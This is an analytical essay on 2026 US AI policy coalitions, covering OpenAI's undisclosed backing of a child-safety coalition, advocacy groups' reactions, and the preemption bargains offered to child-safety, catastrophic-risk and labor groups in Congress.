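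On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new measure, which would make companies check users' ages, bar chatbots from simulating romance with children, and ban advertising aimed at children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it.

Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee for the campaign the day before. The San Francisco Standard investigated how this committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, recruited its members, and *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the findings. In February, the committee emailed child-safety groups about an initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. By March,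 the emails asked groups to endorse general principles instead of the ballot measure, and no longer included the small print. The coalition's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI either.

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state in January, shows that the committee's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". This information was public, but a small charity would have had to look for it.

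The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organizations. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third first learned of it when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. Fairplay's executive director, Josh Golin, had declined to join after learning who was behind the coalition. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, quotes him as saying he did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules" for dealing with children.

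OpenAI and coalition members answered that they were fighting for "the strongest child AI safety law in the nation", according to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. They may be sincere, but their answer does not explain why the emails left out OpenAI's name.

Only two of the 14 members left, but the Standard published its story two weeks after the launch, so it would have missed any later departures. Some of the other members may also have known about OpenAI from the start. Of the three members known to have been unaware, two left. That rate is probably too high to apply to other groups, because people who feel deceived have more reason to talk to a reporter.

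The departures are also an imperfect example of dropping a partner that attracts attack. The two groups apparently left because their partner had misled them, and it took no attack to make them leave. If they had known, they might well have refused to join, as Golin did. The Standard described the coalition's principles as vague but fairly uncontroversial, so the groups probably didn't object to the policy.

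### Opposition to the ballot measure

Other advocates objected to the measure's terms. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to lawmakers from two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California. They warned that the measure covered only "severe harms", which left out emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. If voters approved it, the legislature would also need a two-thirds vote to change it.

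John Bennett, who directs CITED, complained that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the advocates it had been working with. Jim Steyer, Common Sense's founder, presented the deal as strategy and said he would use any political tool that got children most of what he wanted for them. He had a reasonable case, since the governor had just vetoed a stronger bill. But Bennett's complaint shows that a child-safety group can anger its allies by working openly with a company, even without hidden funding.

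OpenAI put the measure on hold in February. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined child-safety and technology policy groups in a letter asking the company to withdraw it. They argued that the measure offered children too little protection and limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," they wrote. EPIC announced the letter on 17 March, the same day the coalition launched.

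### Does the objection apply to philanthropic money?

Child-safety advocates objected to a funder that had hidden its role and stood to gain from the law. OpenAI stood to gain most clearly from the limits on lawsuits, since families were already suing it. Zukas and Gizmodo also point out that Sam Altman has a role in another company that sells age verification. This is a weaker argument, because a law can require age checks without requiring anyone to buy them from that company.

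Foundations don't face lawsuits over chatbots, so the accusation of self-interest mostly does not apply to philanthropic money. The accusation is stronger against donors who own shares in Anthropic, which would have to obey many of the same laws as OpenAI.

It also matters who controls the group. OpenAI's lawyers created the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, while a grant to Fairplay, for example, would go to an organization that already has its own leaders and opinions. Humans First is closer to the OpenAI case because it originated at the Center for AI Safety, but its organizers did not hide this from reporters.

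The objection to secrecy applies here more easily. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes committees that favor AI regulation for routing money through a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can keep its donors' names private. The industry's Leading the Future discloses all its donors, although it also funds a nonprofit that almost certainly has undisclosed ones. Transformer's main funder is on the safety side, so Transformer has little reason to exaggerate this fault. A charity that resigned because OpenAI's name was missing from an email could object to these committees for the same reason.

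Some child-safety organizations work with OpenAI openly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) reports that two of them, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Thorn, gave feedback on the company's April policy plan. In November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million for an international research network. Disclosure does not satisfy everyone. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), Golin dismissed the April plan as "half-measures" meant to quiet public outrage. Groups that share his view would probably be more comfortable with a foundation's money than with a company's, provided they knew where the foundation's money came from.

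### Fairplay and Encode

The best evidence about ties to catastrophic-risk groups is the case of Encode, which works on both child safety and wider AI regulation. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and several other small groups that had criticized its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI suspected that competitors or billionaires were paying for the criticism, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. She also signed the state filing that names OpenAI as the sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI was therefore demanding more openness from Encode than the coalition offered in its own emails.

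Despite the accusation, Fairplay (2026) published a joint statement with Encode on 12 February 2026 welcoming OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the ballot measure. The two groups promised to oppose any similar bill and said industry could not write its own rules for protecting children.

OpenAI was a poor messenger for its attack on Encode, much as Strom Thurmond had been for his attack on Bayard Rustin. Fairplay was already fighting OpenAI, so dropping Encode would have looked like giving in. The same accusation might have worried Fairplay more if it had come from a parents' organization.

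The joint statement is only three sentences long, and Fairplay may think of Encode mainly as another child-safety group. An alliance with PauseAI would be a much harder test. Neither Fairplay's statements nor the reports on OpenAI's coalition mention a child-safety group refusing, ending or publicly defending an alliance with a catastrophic-risk group. These sources are mostly about OpenAI, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that no such break has happened.

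### Plans for a wider alliance

Other links are looser or only planned. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, but none of its five areas of work is specifically about children. *Our Plan*, from a new group called Irreplaceable, proposes bringing child-safety, labor, consumer and climate organizations together in 2027 to agree on a federal agenda. The group hopes this will lead to binding rules by 2030, including "a hard line against catastrophic risk".

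Irreplaceable is probably the organization that the liberal half of Humans First set out to build. The plan does not mention Humans First, but Irreplaceable's aims for the economy, personal freedoms and dangerous AI closely match those in the liberals' job advertisements. If it is that organization, it comes from a group that has already faced attacks over its origins. The plan names no donors, and child-safety groups that remember OpenAI's emails are likely to ask who they are.

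### The Alliance for a Better Future

Conservative child-safety groups have formed their own coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched on 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published a light-touch AI framework. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that nine organizations have members on the alliance's policy council, including the American Principles Project, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Brad Littlejohn of the think tank American Compass chairs the council.

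Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* also lists the Heritage Foundation as a member of the Alliance. So do Macias's (2026) *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech as group warns child safety* and an early version of Mitchell's article. Mitchell's outlet later corrected the article and said Heritage was not a member.

The Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026. Axios, Mitchell and Macias do not say who provides the money. Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* names Tim Estes, a technology entrepreneur who runs an AI company, as founding chairman. Anyone who objected to OpenAI's interest in the California measure has the same reason to ask what Estes's company sells and whether the laws the Alliance wants would help it.

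When donors are undisclosed, critics can more easily claim that child protection is a cover for effective altruist aims. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* makes a broader version of this charge, accusing Dustin Moskovitz and other donors of hiding their intentions behind "the language of 'safety' and 'governance'". The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses effective altruists of using Humans First to promote state AI Bills of Rights. This accusation is closer to child safety because Florida's version covers children's use of companion chatbots.

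Neither attack shows that effective altruists fund the Alliance. The Alliance's launch video is poor evidence of a shared donor. It asks whether people will control AI or AI will control people, which a catastrophic-risk group could have asked, but many other people also worry about losing control of AI. Macias describes the Alliance as building on earlier campaigns for children's safety online, which also suggests that its members did not need effective altruists to give them the idea. A grant from effective altruists to the Alliance would be better evidence for the charge, as would a children's bill with clauses about superintelligence that its supporters could not explain.

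### Parents as spokespeople

The Alliance's video shows parents telling Congress how chatbots harmed their children. Bereaved parents also speak for the more established campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act. Legislators find these parents hard to dismiss as lobbyists because they have an obvious personal reason to speak.

A hidden donor could do more harm when these parents are involved. If reporters found that a billionaire had paid for a mother's trip to Washington, she might have to answer questions about his politics while talking about her child's death. Some parents may also dislike seeing their child's death used to argue about superintelligence. A group that works with them has good reason to avoid partners it cannot easily explain, even ones it trusts.

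But opponents take a risk when they attack a grieving family. ParentsSOS is a group of parents who have lost children to online harms. In a letter to OpenAI published by Fairplay, members of the group accused the company of deliberately addicting users. "Our families deserve accountability, not harassment," said Joann Bogard, one of the founders of ParentsSOS. In the rule for staying or leaving, parents may therefore raise c (the damage if an attack succeeds) while lowering p (the chance that opponents will try an attack that reaches them).

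### Support from both parties

Child-safety groups also need support from both Republicans and Democrats. When the parents wrote their letter, the Kids Online Safety Act had more than 60 Senate cosponsors, a number that required members of both parties. A partner that only one party dislikes can put such a majority at risk.

Effective altruist money is a bigger problem for the conservative groups. Bull Moose Project puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. The Family Policy Alliance could lose supporters if it worked with one of his grantees, while a progressive group might lose very few. Conservatives could protect themselves by campaigning for the same bills through a separate organization, as they already do through the Alliance for a Better Future. They would then have no formal tie to cut if reporters found an embarrassing donor elsewhere in the campaign.

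### The same companies as targets

Child-safety and catastrophic-risk groups often want to restrain the same companies for different reasons. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states, most of them Republicans, sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations echo claims Meta settled in August. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against the company that week. A catastrophic-risk group can support such lawsuits without asking parents to believe that AI might kill everyone.

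Sharing a target makes the two kinds of group less likely to clash, but it doesn't make them need each other. Attorneys general can sue over harm to children without PauseAI's help, and the Future of Life Institute's agreement doesn't make a parent's testimony more convincing. Catastrophic-risk groups probably gain more from the alliance, because parents can describe harm that has already happened. If child-safety groups can get most of what they want alone, an offer of child-safety laws in return for preemption could divide the alliance even without a new story about donors.

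## Have side deals split the AI coalition?

Between July 2025 and June 2026, supporters of preemption made four serious attempts to limit state AI laws. In three of them, they offered something to one part of the opposing coalition. No major group seems to have accepted an offer at its allies' expense. But each offer also threatened state laws that the groups it was meant to benefit wanted to keep, so refusing it did not take much loyalty.

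### A compromise that lasted a day

In summer 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican and longtime advocate of children's online safety, opposed him until the two negotiated a compromise. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses.

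Blackburn withdrew less than a day later. She told the Senate that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology, while the states had passed laws on it. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1.

The compromise offered little to child-safety groups. It would have created no new protections for children and would only have let states keep a power they already had, though even that was uncertain. Cantwell argued the deal would still shield AI and social media companies from lawsuits and state regulation. The compromise would have barred state laws that burden the use of AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, expected extensive litigation over what that meant.

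The bargain was between two senators, so it is better evidence about Blackburn than about child-safety groups. Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for its collapse, which suggests advocates had some influence on Blackburn. The opposition was also smaller than the vote suggests, because senators had little reason to support a proposal that had already failed, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

### The defense bill

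Later that year, House majority leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill with President Trump's support, but he gave up in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the opposing coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters and leftists as having "held strong".

The coalition held, but its members had little to gain by changing sides, because Scalise proposed no meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. Transformer wrote that Scalise and Cruz were probably willing to negotiate but united their opponents by offering so little at first. It predicted that the industry would have to concede far more next time, and the two offers of June 2026 did contain more.

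### Child-safety laws in return for preemption

In June 2026, the White House began negotiating with Blackburn, whose withdrawal had helped defeat the first moratorium. According to Axios, the administration would support age verification rules, the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against deepfakes. In return, it wanted to preempt some state AI laws. Blackburn's office said the package would not preempt every law on AI or child safety.

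This was close to the side deal that could divide child-safety groups from their allies. The Senate bill includes the duty of care that advocates had wanted for years and would apply it to features such as endless scrolling. White House staff presented the plan to four organizations: the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network.

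The details made the offer look worse. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* that the staff presented five points, two of them about preemption. Her sources said those two would preempt state laws that conflicted with the new federal ones, as well as state rules on age verification and parental consent for social media and state laws to protect minors from chatbots. A White House official told her that the administration had no position on these proposals and that the meeting had produced no agreement.

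Some child-safety advocates withheld their support until they could read the text on preemption. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said he and his colleagues would oppose any bill that preempted "far more than what you protect". Another advocate was alarmed by reports that Meta had dropped its opposition, and suspected that a bill Meta could accept would be too weak.

The advocates Mitchell quotes were mainly worried about losing protections for children. That would have been reason enough to refuse the deal even if they had no allies in labor or AI safety. Cochrane's objection was broader, because it would cover any state law that Congress preempted without replacing.

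Child-safety groups were also only one of several obstacles. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reports that White House officials disagreed about how much to preempt, and that the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act had no duty of care. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* adds that Blackburn's withdrawal in 2025 had damaged her relations with Cruz. Blackburn may have returned to a kind of trade she had once abandoned because she was running for governor of Tennessee and could have used a legislative victory.

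Some conservatives disliked the deal for the opposite reason. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, urged the White House to abandon it because it thought the children's bills would restrict free speech online. Concessions that win over one group can therefore lose the support of people who already wanted preemption.

### Rules for advanced AI in return for state laws

Catastrophic-risk groups received their own offer the same month. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act with the support of four colleagues. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents. The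 draft defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer $1 million a day.

In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people used them.

Labor and child-safety groups would have gained much less. The draft included a research center on AI's effects on workers, better data on layoffs and money for AI education, but none of these would have restricted employers. It contained no comparable new protection for children. Representative Erin Houchin, one of its supporters, said it would preserve states' ability to protect children (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

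Catastrophic-risk groups had good reason to consider this offer if they cared only about their own subject. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law can reduce AI risks. He argued that federal agencies could enforce such rules much better than states. An Illinois law, for example, requires audits but lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors. It doesn't explicitly let the state write rules against lax auditors, a power the federal draft would have given an agency.

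### Why the risk groups refused

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed the draft most firmly. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI began running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, a few days before she released the draft.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more sympathetic, praising the draft for its support from both parties and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempted, and that state laws already did far more than the draft for child safety and consumers.

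Bullock wanted Congress to pass an amended version of the draft. He considered the original harmful on balance because its preemption was too broad. He wrote that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones. He expected child-safety advocates and some other opponents to do the same.

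Much of the argument was over the word "development", which the draft defined as what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it and testing its safety. Suppose a state bans chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. If a company can comply only by training the model differently, a court may decide that the law regulates development, even though it looks like a rule about use.

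Bullock thought courts would probably look at a law's effect in this way. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouse operations, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated those operations. By similar reasoning, he thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override state laws on children's chatbots.

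Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) applied the same argument to its allies' causes. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that only developers can repair a model that discriminates against job applicants or suppresses wages. It covers civil rights, labor, children and artists before catastrophic risk. ARI also hosted a press conference at which a vice president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights condemned the draft, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). ARI then released a letter against preemption from more than 200 lawmakers in 42 states.

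ARI's refusal is the clearest evidence of solidarity with allies in the dispute, although self-interest could also explain it. Members of Congress may find it easier to ignore a warning about machines escaping control than one about children or jobs. ARI also believed that the draft contained no substantive requirements for model safety, so it did not consider the offer valuable.

Bullock's reasons were openly practical, so a group could follow his advice without feeling any loyalty to parents' organizations. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass laws on AI, and he expected them to pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks grew. Three years of preemption would therefore block laws that catastrophic-risk groups themselves wanted. He also thought it made no political sense for a bill that did nothing for children to override child-safety laws, which have powerful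 supporters.

### Labor and consumer groups

Labor and consumer groups also opposed the draft. On 18 June, more than 130 organizations, including the Service Employees International Union and Young People's Alliance, asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They argued that states had deliberately coordinated their AI laws and that the conflicting rules industry warned about had not appeared. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), J.B. Branch listed harms the draft did not address, including job discrimination, consumer fraud and damage to young people's mental health.

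The unions had less to gain from the deal than the risk groups did. Giving up state limits on automated hiring in return for a research center would have been a bad bargain for a union even if it had no allies to consider. Earlier that spring, the AFL-CIO and several unions had asked for federal rules on AI at work that states could strengthen, nearly the opposite of what the draft proposed.

Trahan also faced opposition in Massachusetts. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible urged her to reconsider. As a Democrat who needed these groups' voters, she had reason to change the bill even if the risk groups had accepted it.

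### A narrower bill

On 23 July, the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a new version of the bill's core. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the act would preempt only new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This preemption was aimed at three laws in California, New York and Illinois, and would leave states free to protect minors and to regulate how companies use AI. The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

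Several critics came to support the bill, or at least warmed to it. In the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Bullock called it the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said it was meaningfully better than the draft but still had important problems. The Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative child-safety coalition, also praised it. In August, the consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after opposing the June draft, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

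The new terms changed these groups' positions within weeks, as Bullock had predicted. In June, they had therefore opposed the particular terms on offer rather than every federal law that overrides state laws.

Catastrophic-risk groups did not desert their partners by supporting the FRONTIER Act, however. They would give up state laws that they themselves wanted, in exchange for federal laws on the same subjects. Workers and children would keep their state protections. The nearest thing to a loss for labor was the removal of the workforce sections, which had offered research and training.

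Neither ARI nor any union appears in the two releases. Trahan's office collected the praise, so it would have had no reason to quote groups that still objected. ARI and the unions may have opposed the bill, or they may not have commented.

Even the narrower trade carried a risk for the groups that supported it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute for AI Policy, points out that the bill did not tie preemption to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency rules, the ban on state versions would remain. The analysis also notes that the bill had lost the draft's whistleblower protections.

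By December 2026, this trade was no longer part of the main proposals in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, identifies three: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. Each would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, so the coalition's members could support a federal law without breaking with one another. Trump would still have to sign any bill, and he could ask for it to override state laws in return.

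### Loyalty or poor offers?

The two offers of June 2026 could have set the allies against each other, because each side had reason to fear that the other would accept first. To illustrate with arbitrary numbers, suppose a federal law on its own subject is worth 6 to each of two groups. If one group accepts such a law, the other loses state laws worth 8. The table shows the result for one group.

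| | Its ally refuses | Its ally accepts |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 0 | −8 |
| It accepts | 6 | 6 − 8 = −2 |

A group that cares only about itself gains 6 by accepting, whatever its ally does. If both accept, each ends up at −2 instead of the 0 they would have kept by both refusing. A loss of more than 6 for deserting would keep them loyal.

The actual offers were different because a group that accepted would also have lost some of its own state laws. If those laws are worth 7, accepting is worth 6 − 7 = −1 when the ally refuses and −9 when the ally accepts. Refusing is then better in both cases, even for a group with no loyalty. That fits what Cochrane and Bullock said, and it explains why the coalition could survive these offers without much trust among its members.

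Loyalty may still have helped. ARI spent money and time on arguments about workers and civil rights, and groups that campaign together are likely to lose more trust if one of them later changes sides. But the offers were poor enough that nobody can tell how much difference loyalty made.

Cochrane, Steinhauser and Bullock all came close to the same rule: Congress should preempt state laws only if it replaces them with adequate federal protection. A group that follows this rule cannot trade away its allies' laws, whatever it thinks of those allies. The rule is also easier to defend in public than a promise to stay together, because a senator can agree with it without joining a coalition.

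The rule does not prevent members from leaving once they have what they want. Congress could pass a fair law on catastrophic risk one year and a fair law on children the next. Both laws would comply with the rule, but the groups that benefited would have less reason to help with the remaining issues. Unions would be in the weakest position if rules on AI at work came last, particularly because they already disagree with one another about data centers.

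A harder test would be a bill that enacted the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act and left every state law on children alone, but stopped states from regulating AI at work or requiring audits of advanced models. Cochrane would still have to refuse it if he applied his rule consistently, since it would preempt more than it protected. A parents' group that had waited years for the Act might find it very hard to refuse.
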